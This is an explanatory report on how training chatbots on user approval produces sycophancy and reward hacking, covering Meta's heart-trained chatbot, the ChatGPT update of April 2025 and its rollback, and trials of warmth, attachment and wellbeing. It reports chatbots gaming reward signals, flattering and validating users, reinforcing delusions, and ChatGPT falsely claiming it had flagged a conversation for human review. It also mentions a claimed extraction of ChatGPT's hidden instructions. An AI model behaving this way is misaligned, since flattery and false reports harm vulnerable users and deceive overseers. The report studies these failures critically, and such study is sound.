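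In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from borderline cases that the filter let through. Filtering didn't change the ratings, so the remaining conversations closest to harmful validation could still score highest.

### Whether real approval has the same effect

The experiment cannot show how often real people reward harm, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues also accept that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for a risky action to reliably lead to better ratings. They argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward harm.

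This is a good argument if the company collects enough feedback from that minority. In the experiment, every conversation received a rating, whereas real users rarely react. Users give Meta's AI chatbot a heart, or "Love" reaction, on about one reply in a thousand. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted as often as everyone else, a million replies would yield only about 20 hearts from them, though a service with billions of conversations would still collect many.

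Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot on these hearts. The Meta team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot in the second week, so the signal was also a proxy for retention. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would earn a heart, and combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI used a reward similar to the hearts in the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

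They then compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The rise in goodbyes was reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

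The experiment shows that training on real approval can lead to reward hacking even when the reward also covers helpfulness and safety. It does not show the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, but Han and colleagues do not report checking whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so it would make sense to check those conversations.

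When saying goodbye earns a model a heart from the user, a company has a commercial reason to correct the behaviour, because it ends the conversation. The company does not have the same reason to correct flattery that earns a heart and keeps the user talking.

### Training characters to be engaging

Another Meta team made engagement its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both how widely people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much each user engaged with them (by up to 19.4%).

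Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored version 12's replies above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, but engagement per user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. It now aims to keep that rate below 65%.

Nie and colleagues also decided against using predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Like hearts, thumbs-up clicks tend to come at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. They still use the predictions to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

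These precautions keep the proxy consistent with engagement. The paper reports many checks on the replies, including for safety and a preachy tone, but no measure of users' wellbeing.

### What ordinary people reward

The simulated vulnerable users were an extreme case, but ordinary people also like a chatbot that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. The 2026 version in *Science* revised this to 49% and added a third experiment.

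These figures appear to be percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models did so in about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

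The three experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how approving replies changed participants' answers, compared with disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
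|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the study that varied tone and in the live chat, people also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. An operator who trained on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to favour the chatbot that left people less willing to make up with the other person.

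A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. In the second imagined dispute, some people believed a human had written the reply. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling a chatbot as an AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral chatbot. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared flattery with disapproval. Some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people more conciliatory. The researchers also measured intentions soon after a single exchange. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

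### Where the agreement comes from

If people prefer flattery, chatbots trained on their preferences could learn to flatter. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of these preferences, separating appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt.

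The overall preference for agreement was weak. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from five countries. The gap was often largest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

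This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues, whose participants clearly preferred flattery, but the preference depends on the subject. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own questions, so they were more like users who click thumbs-up. A company could therefore reduce the problem by choosing its annotators and examples carefully, but it has less control over which users click thumbs-up.

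Many developers also use a language model as the judge during training, and the judge's instructions can accidentally introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy and had an AI write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers then trained a small model with these instructions and with a second set favouring the opposite value.

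After 10 training steps, models rewarded for the desirable values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%). Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do. The growing gap is also a reason not to dismiss the weak preferences in human data, though the researchers did not train a model on those datasets to test for the same effect.

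The largest effect came after training, when a chatbot received information about its user. The researchers tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

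The profiles described invented people, so these figures do not show how often memory features mislead real users. The vulnerable users in the 2024 experiment also had profiles, which the chatbot learned to exploit during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile could increase inappropriate agreement even without further training. They suggest that chatbots may need to leave profiles out when a question calls for correction or disagreement.

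## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that changed how it learned from users' ratings and used its memory of users. The company withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained the update and checked it before release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct how the company decided to release the update.

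### How the rewards combined

The update changed GPT-4o, the model most people got by default. For each such update, OpenAI's engineers separately test many small changes to the training, combine them in one model and then evaluate it.

During reinforcement learning, each of the model's answers gets scores from several reward signals. These measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets. The model learns from the combined score, so an answer that does badly on one signal can still get a high combined score if it does well enough on another.

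The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The same update changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company has not published the weights or said what the primary signal was.

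An invented example shows how two changes that look harmless can have this effect. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 10 points higher, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 6 points higher. Memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user. The primary signal then counts some of that praise as attentive help and scores the candid reply only 5 points higher.

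| Changes made | Primary signal prefers | Thumbs signal prefers | Higher combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Candid by 10 | – | Candid by 10 |
| Thumbs signal only | Candid by 10 | Flattering by 6 | Candid by 4 |
| Memory only | Candid by 5 | – | Candid by 5 |
| Both | Candid by 5 | Flattering by 6 | Flattering by 1 |

Engineers who tested either change alone would find that training still favoured candour. They would discover the reversal only if they tested both changes together and looked specifically for flattery.

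OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to the *Times*, the teams that examined the update afterwards mainly blamed the ratings, and concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

ChatGPT's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them, including the line "Try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, it would have encouraged ChatGPT to agree with users. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, notes that such instructions affect a model's answers less than training does.

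### The testers and the A/B test

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the *Times* that this was controversial at a company where researchers cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. A spokesperson defended the measure by saying that return visits show ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to", which is also the usual defence of retention on social media.

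The engineers made many versions of the April update and chose a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on small groups of users. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to it and judged how it came across. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

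In its own account, OpenAI says some testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees' version is right, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's post suggests.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support them. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but this work was not part of the launch process.

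Five weeks before the update, OpenAI had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. People who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use was harmful, but it was a reason not to assume that more daily use was good for users.

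OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released HH, and has since called this the wrong decision.

The A/B results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage. Training had already rewarded the model for the kind of answer that earns a thumbs-up, so more thumbs-up clicks would mostly have confirmed that the training worked. Return visits were a separate measure, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery can increase those too.

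The testers were judging whether the praise was deserved, which the other checks did not measure. Staff could have tested the testers' impression by giving HH and the existing model the same few hundred weak plans and mistaken opinions. Reviewers who did not know which model had written each answer could then have counted the unjustified praise.

### Release and rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
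|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release HH |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | It decided to withdraw HH and changed the hidden instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow |
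| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account |

Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI reacted within three days, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. But the update's flattery was crude enough for people to ridicule in public. Users may not notice subtler flattery, and those who enjoy it have little reason to complain.

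The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described as more balanced. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to the *Times*, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

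In its first explanation, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It did not say how it would measure this. HH would have scored well if the measure were return visits, because people came back to it more often.

### What the update caused

The strongest evidence about HH's effects is that its users returned daily at a higher rate in A/B tests. These tests assign versions at random, so HH itself probably caused the increase. OpenAI has not published the size of the increase. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that the wider shift towards training on user feedback greatly increased the number of daily users. One person who had worked on the model called it a "'wow' bump".

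OpenAI also accepts that the HH update led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. No published study measured whether these answers left users worse off.

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The *Times* looked at cases over many months and does not attribute them to HH, which was available for only about five days.

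At least one well-documented case happened after the rollback. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks from May 2025. Over nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

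Transcripts like these are good evidence that a chatbot reinforced someone's delusions, but they cannot show whether the person would have become ill anyway or how common such cases are. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, so some people would have had a crisis while using it whatever it told them. But journalists are unlikely to have found every case in which it did harm.

OpenAI had little data of its own to resolve this. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. User reports could also be mishandled. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

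OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the company's first published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
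| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and these figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI made the estimates months after it withdrew HH, and published no earlier figures for comparison.

Signs this rare are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people, equal to most of the figure for psychosis and mania. It could also miss people who were ill. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

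The A/B test could have provided much better evidence if OpenAI had looked for distress in it. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in an ordinary week, and OpenAI has an accurate detector. Comparing about 34,000 users of HH with the same number using the existing model would then give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 2.4 million users in each group, which is feasible for ChatGPT but probably far more than OpenAI would include in a small test.

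### A colder model and a target for growth

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to formally consider a model's behaviour, including its personality, before each launch. Concerns it could not measure precisely could now block a release, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

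In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. This time it had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

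These are large improvements, although OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and in the tests. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that the method detects.

Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer in some respects. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. An MIT team found that it did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

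Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then announced that it had made the model "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement. By mid-October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers can now choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

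The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach.

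HH had made users more likely to return each day, so the growth target gave OpenAI's employees a reason to favour versions like it. The target does not prove that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy to meet it, since people also return to a chatbot that has become more accurate or useful. The company was also under commercial pressure. ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

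OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily. Some of them objected that its successor, GPT-5.2, discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the old model (Fortune (2026)). This safeguard made the product worse for them, and a company that relied on their ratings would have had a reason to remove the safeguard.

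### Launch tests since the update

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. This covers people who seem to be forming an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing. A language model checks whether answers to a set of difficult conversations break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 50.7% of answers from the August version of GPT-5 passed, compared with 97.6% from the October version.

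The improvement on ordinary conversations may be smaller, because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o counted 42% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about emotional reliance. Across the three areas they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the difficulty is deciding what a good answer is.

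A test of single answers can miss behaviour that emerges gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a newer test, in which a simulated user reacts to each answer and tries to get the chatbot to break the rules, and every answer in the conversation is checked. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied with policy for successive ChatGPT models, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

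| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of answers that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, though the change was not statistically significant. The share that broke the policy on self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, which was significant. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

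Small differences in these percentages can matter in a long conversation. If the risk in each answer were independent, a conversation with 20 answers would have a 20% chance of at least one emotional reliance violation at the June rate and a 55% chance at the August rate. Real violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the result on self-harm. It had seen no increase in undesirable answers during live experiments, and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As with HH, OpenAI gave more weight to results from real users than to a warning from another check. The live evidence was more relevant this time, because it concerned harmful answers instead of popularity. But OpenAI does not report how many people took part or how large an increase the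 experiments could have detected, and a small live test can easily miss a change in how often a rare problem occurs.

Separate tests with stricter rules cover teenage users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance. It adds that, for users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

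In October, however, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its own testing found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two verdicts may be compatible, because OpenAI measures whether answers follow its own policies and whether a new model improves on the last one. A model can do well on both measures and still fall short of an outside group's standard.

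OpenAI's progress on sycophancy is harder to follow because the August 2026 safety report for GPT-5.6 has no section on it, although the GPT-5 report had one a year earlier. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot use the August report to check whether the problem that led to the rollback has returned. The emotional reliance scores cannot replace a sycophancy test, because a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

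Neither OpenAI's tests with simulated users nor Meta's published checks on its AI characters measure wellbeing. OpenAI's tests can detect an answer that breaks a policy, but they cannot show whether a real person becomes lonelier or more attached to the chatbot after hundreds of acceptable answers.

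## Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how a month of conversations with a chatbot affects people. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured enjoyment, attachment and wellbeing separately.

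They did so because addiction research distinguishes liking (enjoying an experience) from wanting (being driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep playing long after the game has stopped being fun. If the same can happen with a chatbot, neither high ratings nor return visits would show that it benefits people.

### Adjusting a model's warmth

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internal workings outsiders can change. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. The other was formal and impersonal. Adding the vector at one layer makes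 the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

new values = original values + λ × steering vector

Suppose three of the original values are 2, −1 and 4, and the matching numbers in the vector are 1, 0 and −2. With λ at 0.5, the layer passes on 2.5, −1 and 3. The trials used five settings of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can get a model to depart from them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the behaviour of models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model's shifted by less than 0.25. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the differences in warmth and that the replies still made sense.

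The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Over a slightly wider range of settings, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trials therefore cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### The two trials

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race, signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

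Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. Before and after the month, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later.

### Liking fell and attachment grew

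After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the month |
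|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | No significant difference | Stable |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Rose, slightly faster with warmer versions |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 points | Fell, slightly faster with warmer versions |
| Intend to seek AI company in future | +5.8 points | Asked only before and after |
| Emotional and social health | No significant difference | Asked only before and after |

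The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank as the month went on.

The evidence for growing attachment has some weaknesses. The sadness question was about conversations being finished "this week", and most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. Sadness also rose among people who used the cold versions. Since the researchers set the timetable, participants couldn't use the chatbot more, which would have been the most obvious sign of wanting it.

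The trial tested behaviour once, at the end, when participants could either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in the trial with a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Within the main trial, the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than the cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

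Averages can also hide people whose liking and wanting diverged. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew sadder about parting while liking the model less. This pattern was more common with warm versions, which produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Discussing emotional matters with a warm version produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with discussing politics with a cold one. These figures count any such change, however small, so they do not mean that 23% of participants became clinically dependent.

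The wellbeing result is more precise. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Over a month of short conversations, the chatbot's warmth therefore made little or no difference to the average person's emotional health. It could still have harmed a small, vulnerable group, and heavier use could have different effects.

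The conversation topic had a slightly larger effect. After a month, people assigned to emotional conversations had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to politics. They did no worse than the single-session group, while the politics group did better. Emotional conversations may therefore have replaced something more useful rather than caused harm, although the comparison with the single-session group was not randomised.

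### Moderate warmth appealed most

Appeal peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, the warmest version, where the model may have shown more emotion than people expect from a machine. People's attachment, their intention to seek AI company and their tendency to see the model as a friend also peaked near 0.5.

To assess existing products, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had another AI score the replies for relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.39. Scores had been rising by 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale, and in the researchers' tests, raising λ by one unit raised the score by about 2.4 points. At that pace, the median model would reach a λ of 0.5 in roughly seven months. Complaints about GPT-5's coldness suggest that developers can also reverse the trend.

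If a company makes its chatbot a little warmer, sees ratings improve and repeats the step, it will stop near 0.5, where ratings peaked. Users' dislike of excessive warmth would protect them from the most extreme versions, but attachment was also strongest near 0.5.

### What a rating after one conversation misses

Developers usually train chatbots on judgements of single replies or conversations, and ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 also drew on one-click ratings. In the trial, such judgements would have exaggerated the appeal of warmth. The lead in engagingness after session *n* was roughly

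11 − 0.36(*n* − 1)

because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Suppose an operator considers the extra attachment a cost worth 7 points (an invented figure). With ratings from the first session, the warm versions come out ahead by 4 points. With ratings from the twentieth, they come out behind by about 3. An operator who relied on early ratings would train the model in the wrong direction, even after allowing for the cost of attachment.

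People still found the warm versions more engaging after 20 sessions, so later ratings alone would not have reversed the choice. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared in another two or three weeks, but the trial ended before then.

Retention may not show whether a chatbot benefits its users. People who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI company in future, although the conversations had not measurably improved their health. This is some evidence against the argument, made by defenders of retention, that people eventually abandon what does not serve them. However, the researchers measured intentions, which people do not always act on.

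The results come from one model, much smaller than the leading ones, and from people who were paid to use it. People who seek out a companion chatbot may react differently. Nearly all the measures were self-reported.

### Time spent with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe the trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

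Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

The differences between the nine groups are closer to causal evidence. People with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than a free choice of topic. However, these estimates adjust for time spent, which the assigned version affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who talked for equally long undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because a person who talks for six minutes by text may be unlike one who does so by voice.

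Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the drop could be seasonal. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that intense emotional use is confined to a small number of users, whose experience may not show up in averages.

In a later trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also reported more in-person contact with people. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Emotional state and broader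 wellbeing did not change significantly.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. A chatbot may therefore displace human company even if it is not especially warm. This could be one reason warmth made no difference to social health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But the people who gave up AI knew they were doing so and may have expected to feel better for it. They had also all agreed to give it up for $40 a week, so they may have been less reliant on it than people who would refuse.

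### Confiding in an AI companion

People who use chatbots mainly for company are harder to study in a randomised trial, because researchers cannot easily assign people to form a friendship. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

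People who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, and the difference was larger among those who confided more. In the researchers' model, more confiding went with slightly higher wellbeing for people with other main uses (a slope of +0.08) and with lower wellbeing for companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). The pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship, so it depends partly on how one defines companionship.

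Overall, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, which is a reason not to treat all heavy use as harmful. But the measure of intensity included emotional connection to chatbots as well as time, and people may score higher on it because they are happy with the service.

These findings come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether confiding in a chatbot lowers wellbeing or unhappy people confide more. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which suggests that isolation leads to at least some of this use. Isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries in which lonely people turned to chatbots and may then have become lonelier.

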